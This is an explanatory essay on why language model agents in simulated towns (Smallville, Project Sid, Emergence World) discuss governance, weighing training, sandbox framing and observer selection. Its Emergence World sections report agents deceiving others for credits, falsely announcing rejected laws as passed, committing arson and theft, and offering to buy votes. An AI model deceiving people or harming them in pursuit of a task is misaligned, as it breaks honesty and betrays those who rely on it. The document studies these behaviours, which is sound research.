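# Why language model agents talk about rules and governance in open-ended sandboxes

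## What counts as raising rules without being asked

A language model agent is a program that runs a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, in a loop with tools and usually a memory, so that it can act over many steps. Researchers sometimes place several agents in an open-ended sandbox, which is a contained environment, such as a simulated town or a shared workspace, where agents can act and talk and no single task ends the run. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town where ten agents running on Claude proposed and passed twelve measures within the first simulated day, including a tax on inactivity.

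The paper describes the agents as having done this "spontaneously", but the agent that proposed the tax had standing instructions to push for "taxes, bounties, penalties, redistribution", and the town came with a hall for voting on proposals. Agents' talk about rules and governance may come from the models themselves or from how people build the sandbox. It may also seem more common than it is because observers notice and publish it more readily than the other things agents talk about. Choosing among these explanations requires first defining what counts as governance and what counts as unprompted.

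### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. It has no access to earlier exchanges unless the next input includes them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code around the model. The harness builds a prompt, reads the model's reply, runs any tool the reply calls for, puts the result into the next prompt and repeats the process. Most of what the model reads at any step is therefore text that a developer wrote or the code assembled. The system prompt comes first and gives standing instructions about who the agent is, where it is and what it may do.

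Simulated towns of this kind go back to Smallville, a village of 25 agents introduced in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). Each one, which the paper calls a generative agent, has a harness with a long-term memory and runs in a cycle.

The cycle starts with observation. At each time step, the program records in plain English what the agent can perceive, including its own actions, in a list called the memory stream. Park and colleagues also wrote a paragraph about each agent, which the program split into the agent's first memories. A pharmacy shopkeeper named John Lin, for example, begins his first day with a memory that he and a colleague like to discuss local politics.

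Next comes retrieval. The stream soon outgrows what fits in a prompt, so the program scores every memory and passes on only the highest:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scores each memory on recency, importance and relevance, rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, and weights the three equally. Before rescaling, recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory, which leaves about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory enters the stream; tidying a room got a 2 and asking a crush on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The program turns both texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) and computes the cosine of the angle between them.

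Reflection happens less often, roughly two or three times a day in Smallville, when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150. The program shows the model the latest 100 records and asks which three broad questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and asks the model to draw general conclusions and cite the memories that support them. The program adds the conclusions to the stream, so later reflections can build on them.

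The model then plans the agent's day in five to eight large pieces, which it breaks into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. At each time step, the program prompts the model to decide whether the agent should continue with the plan or react to what it has just perceived. If the reaction is a conversation, the model writes each line from a prompt that includes the speaker's memories of the other agent.

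A single sentence can have lasting effects through this cycle. Suppose one villager says there should be a meeting about the noise. The model may score the remark as important, so it reappears in later prompts. Reflection may turn it into a general conclusion that the village needs a council, and the next day's plan may set aside an hour for recruiting members. Each villager who hears about the council then stores it in their own memory stream. A charter on day five could originate in one phrase from day one, and an excerpt from day five won't show whether a developer or a model wrote that phrase.

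### Habits, norms, rules and procedures

Political scientists use "governance" more broadly than "government". McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, defines it as the processes by which a group makes, carries out, interprets and reforms its collective decisions, with or without officials. Governance talk therefore means messages that propose, discuss or invoke rules, sanctions, offices, votes or other ways for a group to decide. These messages count whether or not any agent follows the rules. When Akkil and colleagues count new articles in their town's constitution, they likewise note that compliance is a separate empirical question.

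When agents "develop norms", they may be doing any of four things, which observers often confuse. Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995) distinguishes three of them by the parts of a sentence. If several agents share a file, "Agents close the file when they finish with it" describes a shared habit, which the grammar calls a strategy. It specifies who acts, what they do and when. Adding "must" makes the sentence a norm, and also adding "or else the file keeper suspends their access for a day" makes it a rule with a sanction.

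The fourth thing that counts is proposing a procedure for making rules. For example, "A change to the file rules passes if two thirds of the agents vote for it" governs how the rules change, not how agents treat the file. McGinnis calls setting the procedures by which a group makes its policies constitutional choice. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) also distinguishes sentences that create something, such as an office or a voting body, from sentences that regulate behaviour.

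Norms are hard to distinguish from rules in practice. In Frantz and Siddiki's standard example, organic farmers must follow the regulations, or else certifiers must revoke their certification, so the sanction is a second statement with its own responsible actor. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) objects that one can always assume some "or else" outside mere routine. The same dispute arises over agents' messages. For example, "please stop overwriting my work, or people will stop helping you" states a consequence, though a vague one. McGinnis answers that informal disapproval does not count, because nobody holds the position of imposing it. A workable test for transcripts is therefore to look for a stated consequence and someone whose job is to apply it.

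These distinctions change what a case is evidence of. If ten agents all start signing their posts, they have picked up a habit, which is not governance. Agents that vote for a tax have made a rule, but they have not invented a procedure if the developers wrote the voting system, as they did in Emergence World. *Institutional AI* (2026), which applies the same grammar to AI agents, notes that the grammar describes external constraints on behaviour and does not cover inner thought. An observer can therefore classify an agent's sentences without any view on what the model understands by them.

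### Five levels of prompting

Park and colleagues call the social behaviour in Smallville "emergent rather than pre-programmed". They mean that nobody scripted the individual steps, which is true, but somebody could still have planted the idea. Whether an agent raised rules without being asked depends on how much of the governance it received in advance. There are five levels, ordered from most help to least, with invented examples.

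1. Instructed. The system prompt tells an agent to propose one new law each day, and the agent proposes a curfew. Only the content can be spontaneous here. The curfew was the model's choice and the law-making was the developer's.

2. Given machinery for it. Governance machinery means tools or places built for rule-making, such as a voting function, a town hall or a starting constitution. No instruction mentions laws, but the agent's list of tools includes "submit proposal" and "vote" alongside "go to the café", and the agent submits a proposal for quiet hours. It picked one tool out of many, and how soon and how often it does so can be informative. The idea that this group votes on things came with the tool list, which the model reads like any other part of its input.

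3. Given a social theme. The prompt describes twelve settlers on an island with a single well. There is nothing to vote with, but an agent suggests a daily ration and a council to enforce it. Nobody mentioned a council. On the other hand, stories about settlers who are short of water tend to have one, and the model may be continuing a familiar plot.

4. Given only a channel to others. Five agents write separate parts of a computer program and can post to a message board. After two of them overwrite each other's work, one posts: "Nobody edits the main file without saying so here first." The need came out of the work, so "spontaneous" means a good deal more than it does on the island. It may still reflect competence at teamwork more than any pull towards governance as a subject.

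5. Alone with no task. One agent has a notes file, plenty of time and permission to do as it likes, and it writes an essay on how a society of machines should settle disputes. The choice of topic is about as free as it can get. But there is no group for the essay to govern, and even "do as you like" is a prompt to which the model has to write some reply.

Sandboxes often mix levels of help, and two agents in the same run may receive different ones. In Emergence World, one agent's role description called for taxes, while another's called for creating rituals and traditions. It makes sense to classify each case by the most explicit help that agent received, since a hint adds little once the agent has an instruction.

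### Three explanations and their predictions

One explanation is training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, which includes constitutions, committee minutes, forum rules and novels about colonies. Post-training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant. Together these give the model a training prior, which is what it tends to write in a given kind of situation before the details of the case affect its output.

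The sandbox's framing may also introduce the topic of rules, through its roles, tools, scenery and wording. This includes demand effects, a term from experiments on people, in which participants work out what the experimenter is looking for and provide it. A model that reads about a town hall, a constitution and a population of "citizens" could easily infer that the experimenter is looking for talk about governance.

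The remaining explanation is evaluator selection, which covers what observers look for, how they label it and which runs or excerpts they report. Agents may talk about rules no more than they talk about everyday topics, but observers may be more likely to report the talk about rules.

The explanations differ in what should happen when one thing changes and the rest stays fixed:

| | New model, same setting | New setting, same model | New observer, same transcripts |
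|---|---|---|---|
| Training prior | Governance talk changes if the training differed in relevant ways | Some of it persists, even in bare settings | Count stays the same |
| Sandbox framing | Little change among models able to follow the setting | Governance talk rises and falls with the cues | Count stays the same |
| Evaluator selection | Reported amount changes only if observers treat the models differently | Reported amount changes only if observers treat the settings differently | Count changes |

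The column for a new model is easy to misread. Developers train on much of the same public text, so two models that behave alike may have learned the same tendency from it, and their agreement does not show that the setting caused the behaviour. A difference between models is more informative. Akkil and colleagues found that populations running on different models governed themselves to very different degrees in the same town, so the town alone does not produce the behaviour. Their comparison does not show how any of those models would act in a place without a town hall.

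All three explanations can be true at once. A prior is a tendency to act a certain way in a certain kind of situation, so it needs a situation to bring it out. Suppose a model drafts a charter in 2 of 20 runs in a plain workspace and in 15 of 20 runs in a settlers' village. The village explains the increase, but something about the model must explain the 2 charters in the plain workspace and why it responded to the village with a charter rather than something else. If the researchers then publish only the three liveliest village runs, readers will get the impression that the model drafts a charter every time.

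### Dispositions, and the trouble with a single transcript

People are usually interested in claims about a model's dispositions. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under stated conditions, and it has to show up across varied wordings and settings. Salt in a jar is soluble even though it isn't dissolving, because it would dissolve in water. Likewise, a model could be disposed to propose rules whenever it shares a scarce resource with other agents, yet never mention a rule while fixing a spreadsheet. The claim "This model likes governance" names no conditions, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

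The conditions should include the harness. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent's behaviour comes from the model, the surrounding system and the context together, and that the model "enables but does not determine" it. The paper concludes that researchers should test hypotheses both by observing agents and by changing one of these factors to see what follows.

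A single transcript contains no such change. It also records only one outcome of a partly random process, and a long run gives rare messages many chances to appear. Suppose each message has a 1% probability of raising rules, independently of the others. A run of 500 messages then has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one such message. If the probability per message is 0.1%, the chance is still 39%. A long log can therefore contain a striking passage even if the tendency to raise rules is very weak.

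The messages are also not really independent, since the memory cycle feeds earlier remarks into later prompts. One chance proposal can set off a hundred replies, votes and amendments, which together may provide little more evidence than the first message. Repeating the whole run avoids this problem, unlike counting more messages. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the broad pattern in each town held up. However, their published figures come from one representative run per town, scored on a list of indicators that they describe as "deliberately partial", and they decline to rank the models on that basis. The repeats are better evidence about dispositions than the famous first day. The most useful runs would be ones that nobody in that study set out to do, with the same agents in the same town but without the voting hall or the instruction to push for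 taxes.

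## Early simulated towns: Smallville and Project Sid

Smallville, a village of 25 agents, had houses, shops, a café, a bar, a park, a school and a dorm, but no voting hall. It still had a mayoral race, and Park and colleagues write that one agent's candidacy became "the talk of the town". Project Sid, a set of simulations that the company Altera published the year after Smallville, gave agents a constitution to amend. Both ran on models that developers have since replaced, but later papers still cite the simulations as examples of social behaviour that emerged without a script.

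### The mayoral race in Smallville

The researchers set up the mayoral race before the run started by writing into the memory of one agent, Sam Moore, that he was running. They also gave Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party there. All 25 agents, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo (a version of the model behind ChatGPT), then interacted for two days of game time.

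To measure how far each piece of news spread, Park and colleagues asked every agent at the end whether it knew about the party and who was running for mayor. When an agent knew, they searched its memory stream for the conversation in which it had heard the news, and they always found one. Eight agents (32%), including Sam, knew that he was running, and 13 (52%), including Isabella, knew about the party.

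The party is a useful comparison because it started in the same way as the candidacy but had nothing to do with politics. News of the candidacy didn't spread as far, which suggests that the model had no strong pull towards politics. The comparison is loose, though, because Isabella met customers at work and a party gives its host a reason to tell people. The party also led to joint action, with five of the twelve invited agents turning up, while Park and colleagues report no vote for mayor.

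The agents' own contribution to the race was conversation. Sam met Tom Moreno at the grocery store and told him that he had been in local politics for years and wanted to bring in new ideas. Tom later discussed Sam's chances with John Lin, the pharmacy shopkeeper, who had heard the news from someone else. The agents also formed opinions of Sam. In one excerpt Tom thinks that Sam has been working hard in the community, and in another he tells Isabella that Sam is out of touch with it. When a user posing as a reporter asked John who was running, John replied that he, Tom and a neighbour had all agreed to vote for Sam because they liked his platform.

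Nobody wrote those lines in advance, but some of their content can be traced. John started with an interest in local politics and a memory that Sam was a kind and nice man. Other content seems to have no source in the village. Sam mentions no policies in his published conversation with Tom, so the platform that John liked may never have existed. Isabella told an interviewer that Sam would make an announcement the next day, though she and Sam had never discussed one. A model can produce talk like this about any candidate because its training text includes so much writing about elections.

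Sam belongs at the instructed level. His memory of running for mayor already implied an office, an election and voters, so no villager had to think of them. The seven other agents who knew about the race are harder to place. No developer told them about it, but the news started with Sam, whom a developer had told. They discussed an election once a neighbour brought it up, which is much weaker evidence than proposing one would be. Nobody in the published conversations suggests a new rule, a council or a different way to choose a mayor.

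Users could speak to an agent as its "inner voice", which made the agent more likely to treat a statement as an order. When a user, speaking as John's inner voice, told him that he was going to run against Sam, John entered the race and told his wife and son.

Park and colleagues also suspected that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, had made the agents too agreeable. Isabella rarely said no when others suggested adding events to her party, such as a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and over time she took on their interests. By the end of the run, Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, was inspired by "local politics, medication development, and mathematical patterns in nature", which look like subjects he picked up from his neighbours. Someone who saw only the last day of the run could easily think his interest in politics came from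 the model itself.

Accounts of the village often leave out the origin of the mayoral race. In *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Park says, "We didn't design anything at a societal level." That fairly describes the process, but the office of mayor came from the researchers. The article mentions that they suggested the party, yet it describes the candidacy only as one character telling others that he was running. Zhang and colleagues likewise list the party among behaviours that are "not pre-programmed", without mentioning that Isabella started with the idea.

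### Division of labour in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that live in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials from a world of blocks and craft them into tools and other goods. Altera's post introducing the work, *What is Project Sid?*, lists democracies, social norms, hierarchies and religion among the subjects the company investigated, so politics was part of the research agenda.

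The agents' harness runs about ten modules at once, including memory, speech, goals and awareness of other agents. These modules can contradict each other. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, an agent asked for a pickaxe might say "Sure thing!" while its action module sends it off exploring. They therefore added a Cognitive Controller, which makes each high-level decision and passes it to both speech and action. An experiment on taxes needs something like this, because an agent that agrees to a tax in conversation also has to walk to the chest and pay it.

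Before turning to taxes, Ahn and colleagues tested whether agents would divide up work. They placed 30 agents with identical personalities in one village for 20 minutes, with the shared goal of surviving together and making the village efficient. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the program showed each agent what the others were doing and prompted it to set a subgoal. GPT-4o then inferred each agent's role from its recent subgoals, serving as an LLM judge (a language model that labels or scores other models' output).

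The agents became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths. They mostly kept these roles and acted on them. For example, farmers gathered seeds and guards crafted fences. When the researchers removed the module for awareness of others, the agents' roles became alike and did not last. Specialisation therefore depended on agents keeping track of one another. Akkil and colleagues later called this specialisation "spontaneous", which fits the choice of roles better than their stability, because the researchers had prompted each agent to keep its current subgoal unless it had none or had already accomplished it.

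Ahn and colleagues also changed the one-sentence shared goal while keeping the personalities and remembered locations the same, and this changed which roles existed. A village with the goal of creating a military society produced scouts and strategists, and one with an artistic goal produced curators and collectors. Smallville had no such comparison.

These villages are at the level of a social theme. None of the roles that Ahn and colleagues name is a political office, even though every agent's memory included the location of a town hall. This is weak evidence against a strong pull towards governance, because the judge was labelling subgoals about work, 20 minutes is a short time for a village to develop a need for a mayor, and Ahn and colleagues don't report how often agents talked about running the village.

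### The tax and the constitution

Ahn and colleagues write that long-term progress would require agents to develop their own rules and turn them into laws. As a step towards that, the researchers supplied the laws and studied whether agents would follow and change them.

Each run had 29 agents. Twenty-five were constituents, who had trades such as building, paid tax and voted. Three were influencers who campaigned for or against taxation, and one was an election manager in a remote location. The starting constitution set a tax of 20% of an agent's inventory. In each tax season, agents received a signal and had 20 seconds to put items into a community chest.

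| Minute | Step | What the researchers fixed | What the models decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Five tax seasons | The 20% rate, the signals and the chests | How much to deposit |
| 5 | Constituents and influencers comment on the constitution | The request for comments, including "What should change?" | The comments |
| 6 | The election manager drafts amendments | The manager's job and the format | The wording |
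| 7 | Constituents vote | A choice of yes, no or abstain on each amendment | The votes |
| 8 | The election manager tallies the votes and the constitution changes | The procedure | The new wording |
| 10–20 | All agents receive the new text, and five more tax seasons follow | The signals and the chests | How much to deposit |

The influencers had firm instructions about taxes. Thorin's description made him an anti-tax warrior and community leader who thought 20% was "incredibly high" and wanted a rate of around 5–10%. Lira, a pro-tax miner, wanted at least 25%.

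Before the amendments, constituents paid roughly 20% in tax, whether influencers were campaigning for or against taxes. In one anti-tax run, the rate in the constitution then fell to 5–10%, and the average payment fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. The new rate in the anti-tax run matches the range in Thorin's description. Constituents still had to vote for the cut, but the rate could have reached the ballot without any of them repeating it, because influencers also sent comments to the election manager, who was instructed to draft amendments reflecting all opinions.

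Ahn and colleagues ran two comparison conditions, each with four runs per kind of influencer. In the first, they froze the constitution so that comments could not change it. Payments stayed constant, which suggests that agents paid what the constitution specified and that campaigning alone did not change their payments. In the second, they removed the modules for social awareness, goals and grounding. Payments then rose after the amendments under both kinds of influencer, instead of moving in opposite directions.

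The experiment is good evidence that a written rule can change what agents do, and that a few persistent campaigners can change the rule. It provides little evidence that agents raise politics unasked, because an instruction prompted every political step. For example, the description of Builder Axel, a constituent, covered constructing buildings and buying materials but didn't mention government. The request for comments then showed him the constitution and asked what to change, and the ballot prompt described him as "a citizen and voter". The constituents therefore belong at the instructed level along with the influencers and the manager, and all of them acted within governance procedures that the experiment supplied.

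Even obeying the tax may amount to little more than following a prompt, since the researchers gave the agents the constitution as text. They chose not to include any agents to enforce the law, so the tax was a norm with no sanction behind it, but the constituents paid it anyway. In several runs, a constituent whose job was guard came close to inventing enforcement by guarding the community chests, although the job title already suggested this.

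Ahn and colleagues did not run two conditions that would have revealed more about spontaneity. Runs without influencers would show what constituents want to change when merely asked, and runs without the request for comments would show whether they ask for a change at all.

### Preachers and an unplanned town hall

The religion experiment used Smallville's method on a larger scale. Ahn and colleagues placed 500 agents in and around six towns for two and a half hours. Twenty were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to a Flying Spaghetti Monster. The priests had personalities that drove them to convert others. The researchers counted an agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". The numbers of direct and indirect converts were both still growing after two hours.

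The measure is generous, since an agent that turned a priest down by name would count as a convert, and no agent could lose that status later. The researchers also wrote the doctrine and the urge to preach it. Planting an idea helps researchers study how ideas spread, because they can trace it from a known starting point from one agent to the next, but it can't show whether the agents would have come up with the idea themselves.

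More fundamentally, Ahn and colleagues write that their agents cannot show democratic systems emerging from nothing, because the underlying models learned from human writing in which such systems already exist. This applies to every simulation built on these models. An agent that called for a council without any cue would be recalling an institution that people had invented. By leaving out the constitution and the candidate, researchers could still test whether an agent would call for one at all.

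The 500-agent run comes closest to such a test, though it wasn't designed as one. Apart from the priests, the agents had personalities generated by a language model, and their memories held the towns' names and locations. The published set-up includes no constitution or ballot. The researchers used a language model to summarise the agents' goals and list the ideas that had circulated. Most of the 13 entries are about activities such as dance parties, talent shows, meditation circles and pranks. One is "Virtual and Community Town Halls", whose description mentions collective decision-making.

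The social theme suggests that some agents planned meetings about how to run things. Its entry doesn't include a count, so it could cover a handful of agents or a hundred, and one of them may have been a civic organiser from the start because of its generated personality. The word "virtual" is odd for agents who already live inside a video game, and it suggests a stock phrase from ordinary writing about companies and local government. To find out more, someone would have to search the logs for the first agent to propose a town hall and read the personality it started with.

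## One simulated town run by five different populations

Emergence World varied the language model behind the agents, whereas Project Sid kept the model and varied a village's goal. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of one town in parallel for 15 days, with the same roles, rules and tools. Four towns had ten agents each and used one model per town: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four models. If the setting alone produced the governance, the five towns should have ended up with similar amounts of it.

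### How the town worked

The town has more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall, and its clock and weather follow New York City's. Agents can also read live news and search the internet. They act only by calling one of more than 120 tools, and the harness discards anything else they write. Many tools work in only one place, so an agent has to walk to the library to do research and to the town hall to draft a proposal or vote on one.

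Agents lose energy constantly and die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by pitching its recent achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve grants. Agents can also give credits to each other or steal them.

A proposal passes when 70% of all agents support it. With ten agents alive, it needs seven votes, and the proposer's vote counts automatically, so six others must support it. A separate language model called the Town Hall Administrator then carries out the decision. It can amend the constitution, register a new tool that an agent has written, or create or remove an agent.

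### What the agents read about governance

The Emergence World harness rebuilds the system prompt at the start of every turn, so every agent reads about the town hall each time. In Smallville, Sam's plan to run for mayor reached the prompt only when it scored well against his other memories.

The prompt that Akkil and colleagues released lists "civic duties" for agents. One is to engage with town hall proposals "with a critical mind", and another is to "propose new tools at Town Hall" if they lack the tools to succeed. Agents also have a need called Influence, and the first way listed to refill it is to "get proposals accepted at Town Hall".

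Six of the ten role descriptions also direct the agent towards proposals, laws or governance. Spark, the innovation leader, is told to aim for "the highest rate of proposals submitted" in the city. Kade, the risk researcher, should "propose controversial laws". Anchor is called the conflict mediator but is told to start conflicts, including through town hall proposals. Flora, the resource strategist, is the one told to push for taxes. The scientist and the explorer should use proposals to get new capabilities. The roles of the other four, the behaviour analyst, the intelligence specialist, the capability architect and the community anchor, don't mention any of these topics.

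The town also has a constitution, which starts with five articles. Article 1 states that the constitution "is not final" and explains how to amend it. Article 2 requires every agent to take part in town hall proposals and treats "silence or non-participation" as a violation of civic duty. Article 3 treats stagnation as a breach of the social contract and recognises no claim of progress without "a verifiable artifact". It also calls the town hall "a secondary utility", which is almost the only discouragement from governance the agents received.

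The agents received rules against crime from the constitution, notes in the system prompt and the descriptions of individual tools. The notes and descriptions also present these crimes as options. The prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain Influence, then adds that "physical violence is criminal". The arson tool's description reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues included such tools to create "genuine moral dilemmas", so an agent that set fire to a building was also using an option the simulation provided.

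Every agent was therefore instructed to vote and had at least a conditional instruction to make proposals, so no agent in this town raised governance unprompted. The models could still affect how many laws they made and what those laws were about.

### What each population did

The table gives the main results from one run of each town. The crime totals come from Akkil and colleagues' post presenting the study, and the other figures come from their paper. A verified deception is a statement that they confirmed was false by checking the town's records.

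| Town | Activity at the town hall | New articles | Alive at the end | Crimes | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 proposals, 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Moderate voting, some dissent | 12 | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | Most participation, much dissent | 15 | 3 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | A few proposals | 0 | 0 (all dead within 4 days) | 183 | 4 |
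| GPT-5-mini | Proposals but no votes | 0 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |

The 32 articles that Claude's agents added covered subjects such as taxes on inaction, accountability for wagers and standards for falsifiable claims. Much of this can be traced to the agents' role descriptions and to Article 3. Flora's role description called for an economy that punishes inaction, and Kade's called for wagers. Article 3 required verifiable artifacts for claims of progress, and the falsifiability standard, which Anchor proposed on the first day, extended that requirement to all public research.

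The "Agent Reputation Protocol: Earned Trust Scores", also from the first day, is a harder case. It came from Anvil, the capability architect, whose role mentions neither proposals nor reputation. It is probably the best candidate for a law that the model came up with on its own. But Anvil's job was to define solutions when something was missing, and the prompt already had a place for how much each agent trusted its acquaintances.

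Claude's agents rarely disagreed with each other. Akkil and colleagues call their 98% approval rate a "rubber-stamp dynamic". It arose even though the prompt told agents not to "simply vote 'for' everything". The agents followed the instruction to take part much better than the instruction to be critical. This resembles the agreeableness that Park and colleagues suspected in Smallville.

But the figure covers only votes cast. The 332 votes average 5.7 per proposal, close to the six that a proposal needed in addition to its author's. On a typical proposal, about three of the ten agents did not vote. Some may have disagreed, and others may have been elsewhere in town when the sixth vote came in.

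Agents also talked about governance in the two towns that added no new articles, which a count of new articles misses. GPT-5-mini's agents submitted proposals that nobody voted on. Grok's agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could verify only one completed trade, in which two agents exchanged votes and no credits moved. On the first day in Grok's town, Flora threatened Anchor with the words "tax evaders pay first", although the town's starting constitution had no tax. Anchor threatened a "town-wide conflict bounty" after Flora robbed it. Taxes and bounties both appear in Flora's role description.

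### How much of the difference came from the model

Grok's and GPT-5-mini's agents added nothing to the constitution, and their early deaths can't explain why. Both groups had several days to pass measures, and Claude's agents passed twelve on the first day.

It is still hard to tell from GPT-5-mini's result how interested its agents were in constitutions, because they did very little of anything. Only 21% of the tools were used by at least three of the ten agents, compared with 73% in the Claude town, and the whole population published 12 posts. The agents died because they didn't take the actions that would have kept them alive, such as recharging their energy.

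Claude and Gemini make a better comparison. Both populations survived the full 15 days. Their agents explored most of the town, used a similar range of tools and published similar numbers of posts (Claude's 249, Gemini's 281). Yet Claude's agents added 32 articles, while Gemini's added 12. The setting and level of activity were about the same, so the model must account for much of the gap.

The number of articles depends on how readily agents agree as well as how much they want to legislate, so a higher count need not mean that Claude is more drawn to governance. A proposal needed 70% support, and agents in the Gemini town cast between 55% and 85% of their votes in favour, so some proposals probably failed there that Claude's agents would have passed.

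Claude may also simply follow instructions more faithfully. Its agents took part in the town hall, as the constitution required, and committed none of the crimes that the prompt forbade. A model that follows instructions closely would appear interested in governance in any town whose prompt asks for it, and might appear just as interested in any other activity the prompt required. Removing the civic duties and the proposal-writing roles while keeping the town hall would help separate these explanations. Akkil and colleagues didn't do this, and all five towns used the same ten roles.

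The runs also differed in slightly more than the models' training. One line of the prompt told each agent which model powered its "brain", so a model could in principle have acted to match its reputation. The Grok version does not reason before it answers. Akkil and colleagues chose models for their low cost and describe them as "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" variants, which fits three of the four but not Claude Sonnet. Some of Claude's advantage in keeping a town running could therefore come from greater general ability.

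Developers have since released successors to all four models. Akkil and colleagues have announced a second season with newer models from the same four developers, including Claude Opus 4.7 and a reasoning version of Grok. It will also include another mixed town. As of early December 2026, they do not seem to have published its results. Repeating the experiment with stronger models would show whether the first season's ranking had more to do with ability than with differences between developers.

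### Mixing the models

The mixed town had three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Its agents took part in governance more than any other population but agreed much less than the Claude population did. Akkil and colleagues describe gridlock as an approval rate below 55%. They put the mixed town's rate near that line in their paper, but in the healthier range above it in their post. The crime total is 352 in the post, while the paper's counts for each agent add up to 237.

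One episode in this town looks more like a response to circumstances than any of the laws passed on the first day in the Claude town. When few agents were left alive, the survivors approved a proposal to create a new one named Lux. The administrator marked the proposal as implemented, but no new agent appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival. They adopted a welcome protocol and an act to restore the town's historical records, and the two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, published an open letter to Lux.

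Agents in the Claude and Gemini towns had the same power to create members, but these towns lost nobody, and none of their proposals had adding members as its main aim. The subject therefore came up where the population had a reason to raise it. The town hall provided the means, and no role description included recruitment.

It would be useful to know whether Claude's agents wrote most of the mixed town's 15 articles, since this would show whether they carried their habit of law-making into a less agreeable population. Akkil and colleagues don't break down the proposals by agent. They do so for crimes, and there the company an agent kept seems to have mattered:

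| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. For Claude, the drift consists of three acts in 8,168 actions. Kade intimidated Flora once and stole from Flora twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library. One agent's revenge on an arsonist is weak evidence that Claude had absorbed new norms. Grok's tenfold drop is much larger, but Grok played only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, so its roles changed along with the agents around it.

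### No crimes and the most deception

The Claude town's clean record covers punches, thefts and arson, each of which has its own tool. Lying has no tool, so to find it Akkil and colleagues had an LLM judge flag suspicious actions and then checked the flags against the records. The Claude town had the most verified cases, with 18. In each, an agent pleaded poverty to other agents, typically claiming that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, when the ledger showed that it still had some.

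The total probably overstates how dishonest the Claude town was. An agent that sent the same false plea to five others was counted five times, and Akkil and colleagues estimate that all the flags in this town came from about six episodes. The town also had ten living agents for 15 days, which gave them more time to lie. Grok's agents produced four verified cases in about four days, nearly the same daily rate. In the mixed town, agents running on Gemini produced ten of the twelve verified deceptions, and agents running on Claude produced none.

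Claude's agents were very law-abiding but still lied for money, which is harder to dismiss. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts, but the rule texts they reproduce ban only violence, theft and arson. The agents obeyed the rules spelled out in the prompt, which did not include one against lying. This fits the idea that they were following instructions closely, and it counts against reading their 32 articles as a sign of unusual civic virtue.

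The Claude town's own laws may have encouraged some deception. Akkil and colleagues set aside 11 further flags from the town because they belonged to two declared experiments, in which agents agreed to spread false claims and measure how the population reacted. In one experiment, Anvil asked Spark to publish the false claim as a blog or billboard post. The town's articles on falsifiability were meant to make claims more reliable, but they rewarded this kind of testing, which gave agents a reason to publish false claims.

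Agents in the mixed town also lied about its laws. Flora announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE" when the town had rejected it. Another agent voted on a proposal that failed, then declared 37 hours later that it had passed. A message may therefore cite a rule that doesn't exist, and a reader who has only the conversation can't tell.

### What happened when someone enforced the rules

In the first season, agents could report a crime at the police station, but nothing happened to the offender. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin examined what enforcement would change. The original engine was not public, so they rebuilt the town at a smaller scale, with 39 tools, from the released prompts, roles, constitution and logs. They completed 79 main runs of two or three simulated days each. All ten agents ran on a newer Grok model, because Grok had produced the worst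 outcome in the original study and the earlier version had been retired.

The rebuilt town also differed in its incentives. In the original logs, crime brought the offender nothing of value, and Influence, the promised reward for passing a proposal, was only a number in the prompt with no effect. From their second study onwards, Hyland-Wood and colleagues rewarded crime, setting the reward high enough to produce at least ten crimes per simulated day in pilot runs. Their crime totals are therefore weak evidence of how violent Grok is when left alone, and the comparisons between conditions are more useful.

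The study compared two ways of enforcing the rules. Under prevention, the software blocked every attempt to use a crime tool. Under deterrence, crimes went ahead, but victims and witnesses could report them, and a proven report brought an automatic penalty. One version of deterrence decided at random whether a report was proven, using a probability taken from Australian crime statistics. The other checked reports against a signed record of every action.

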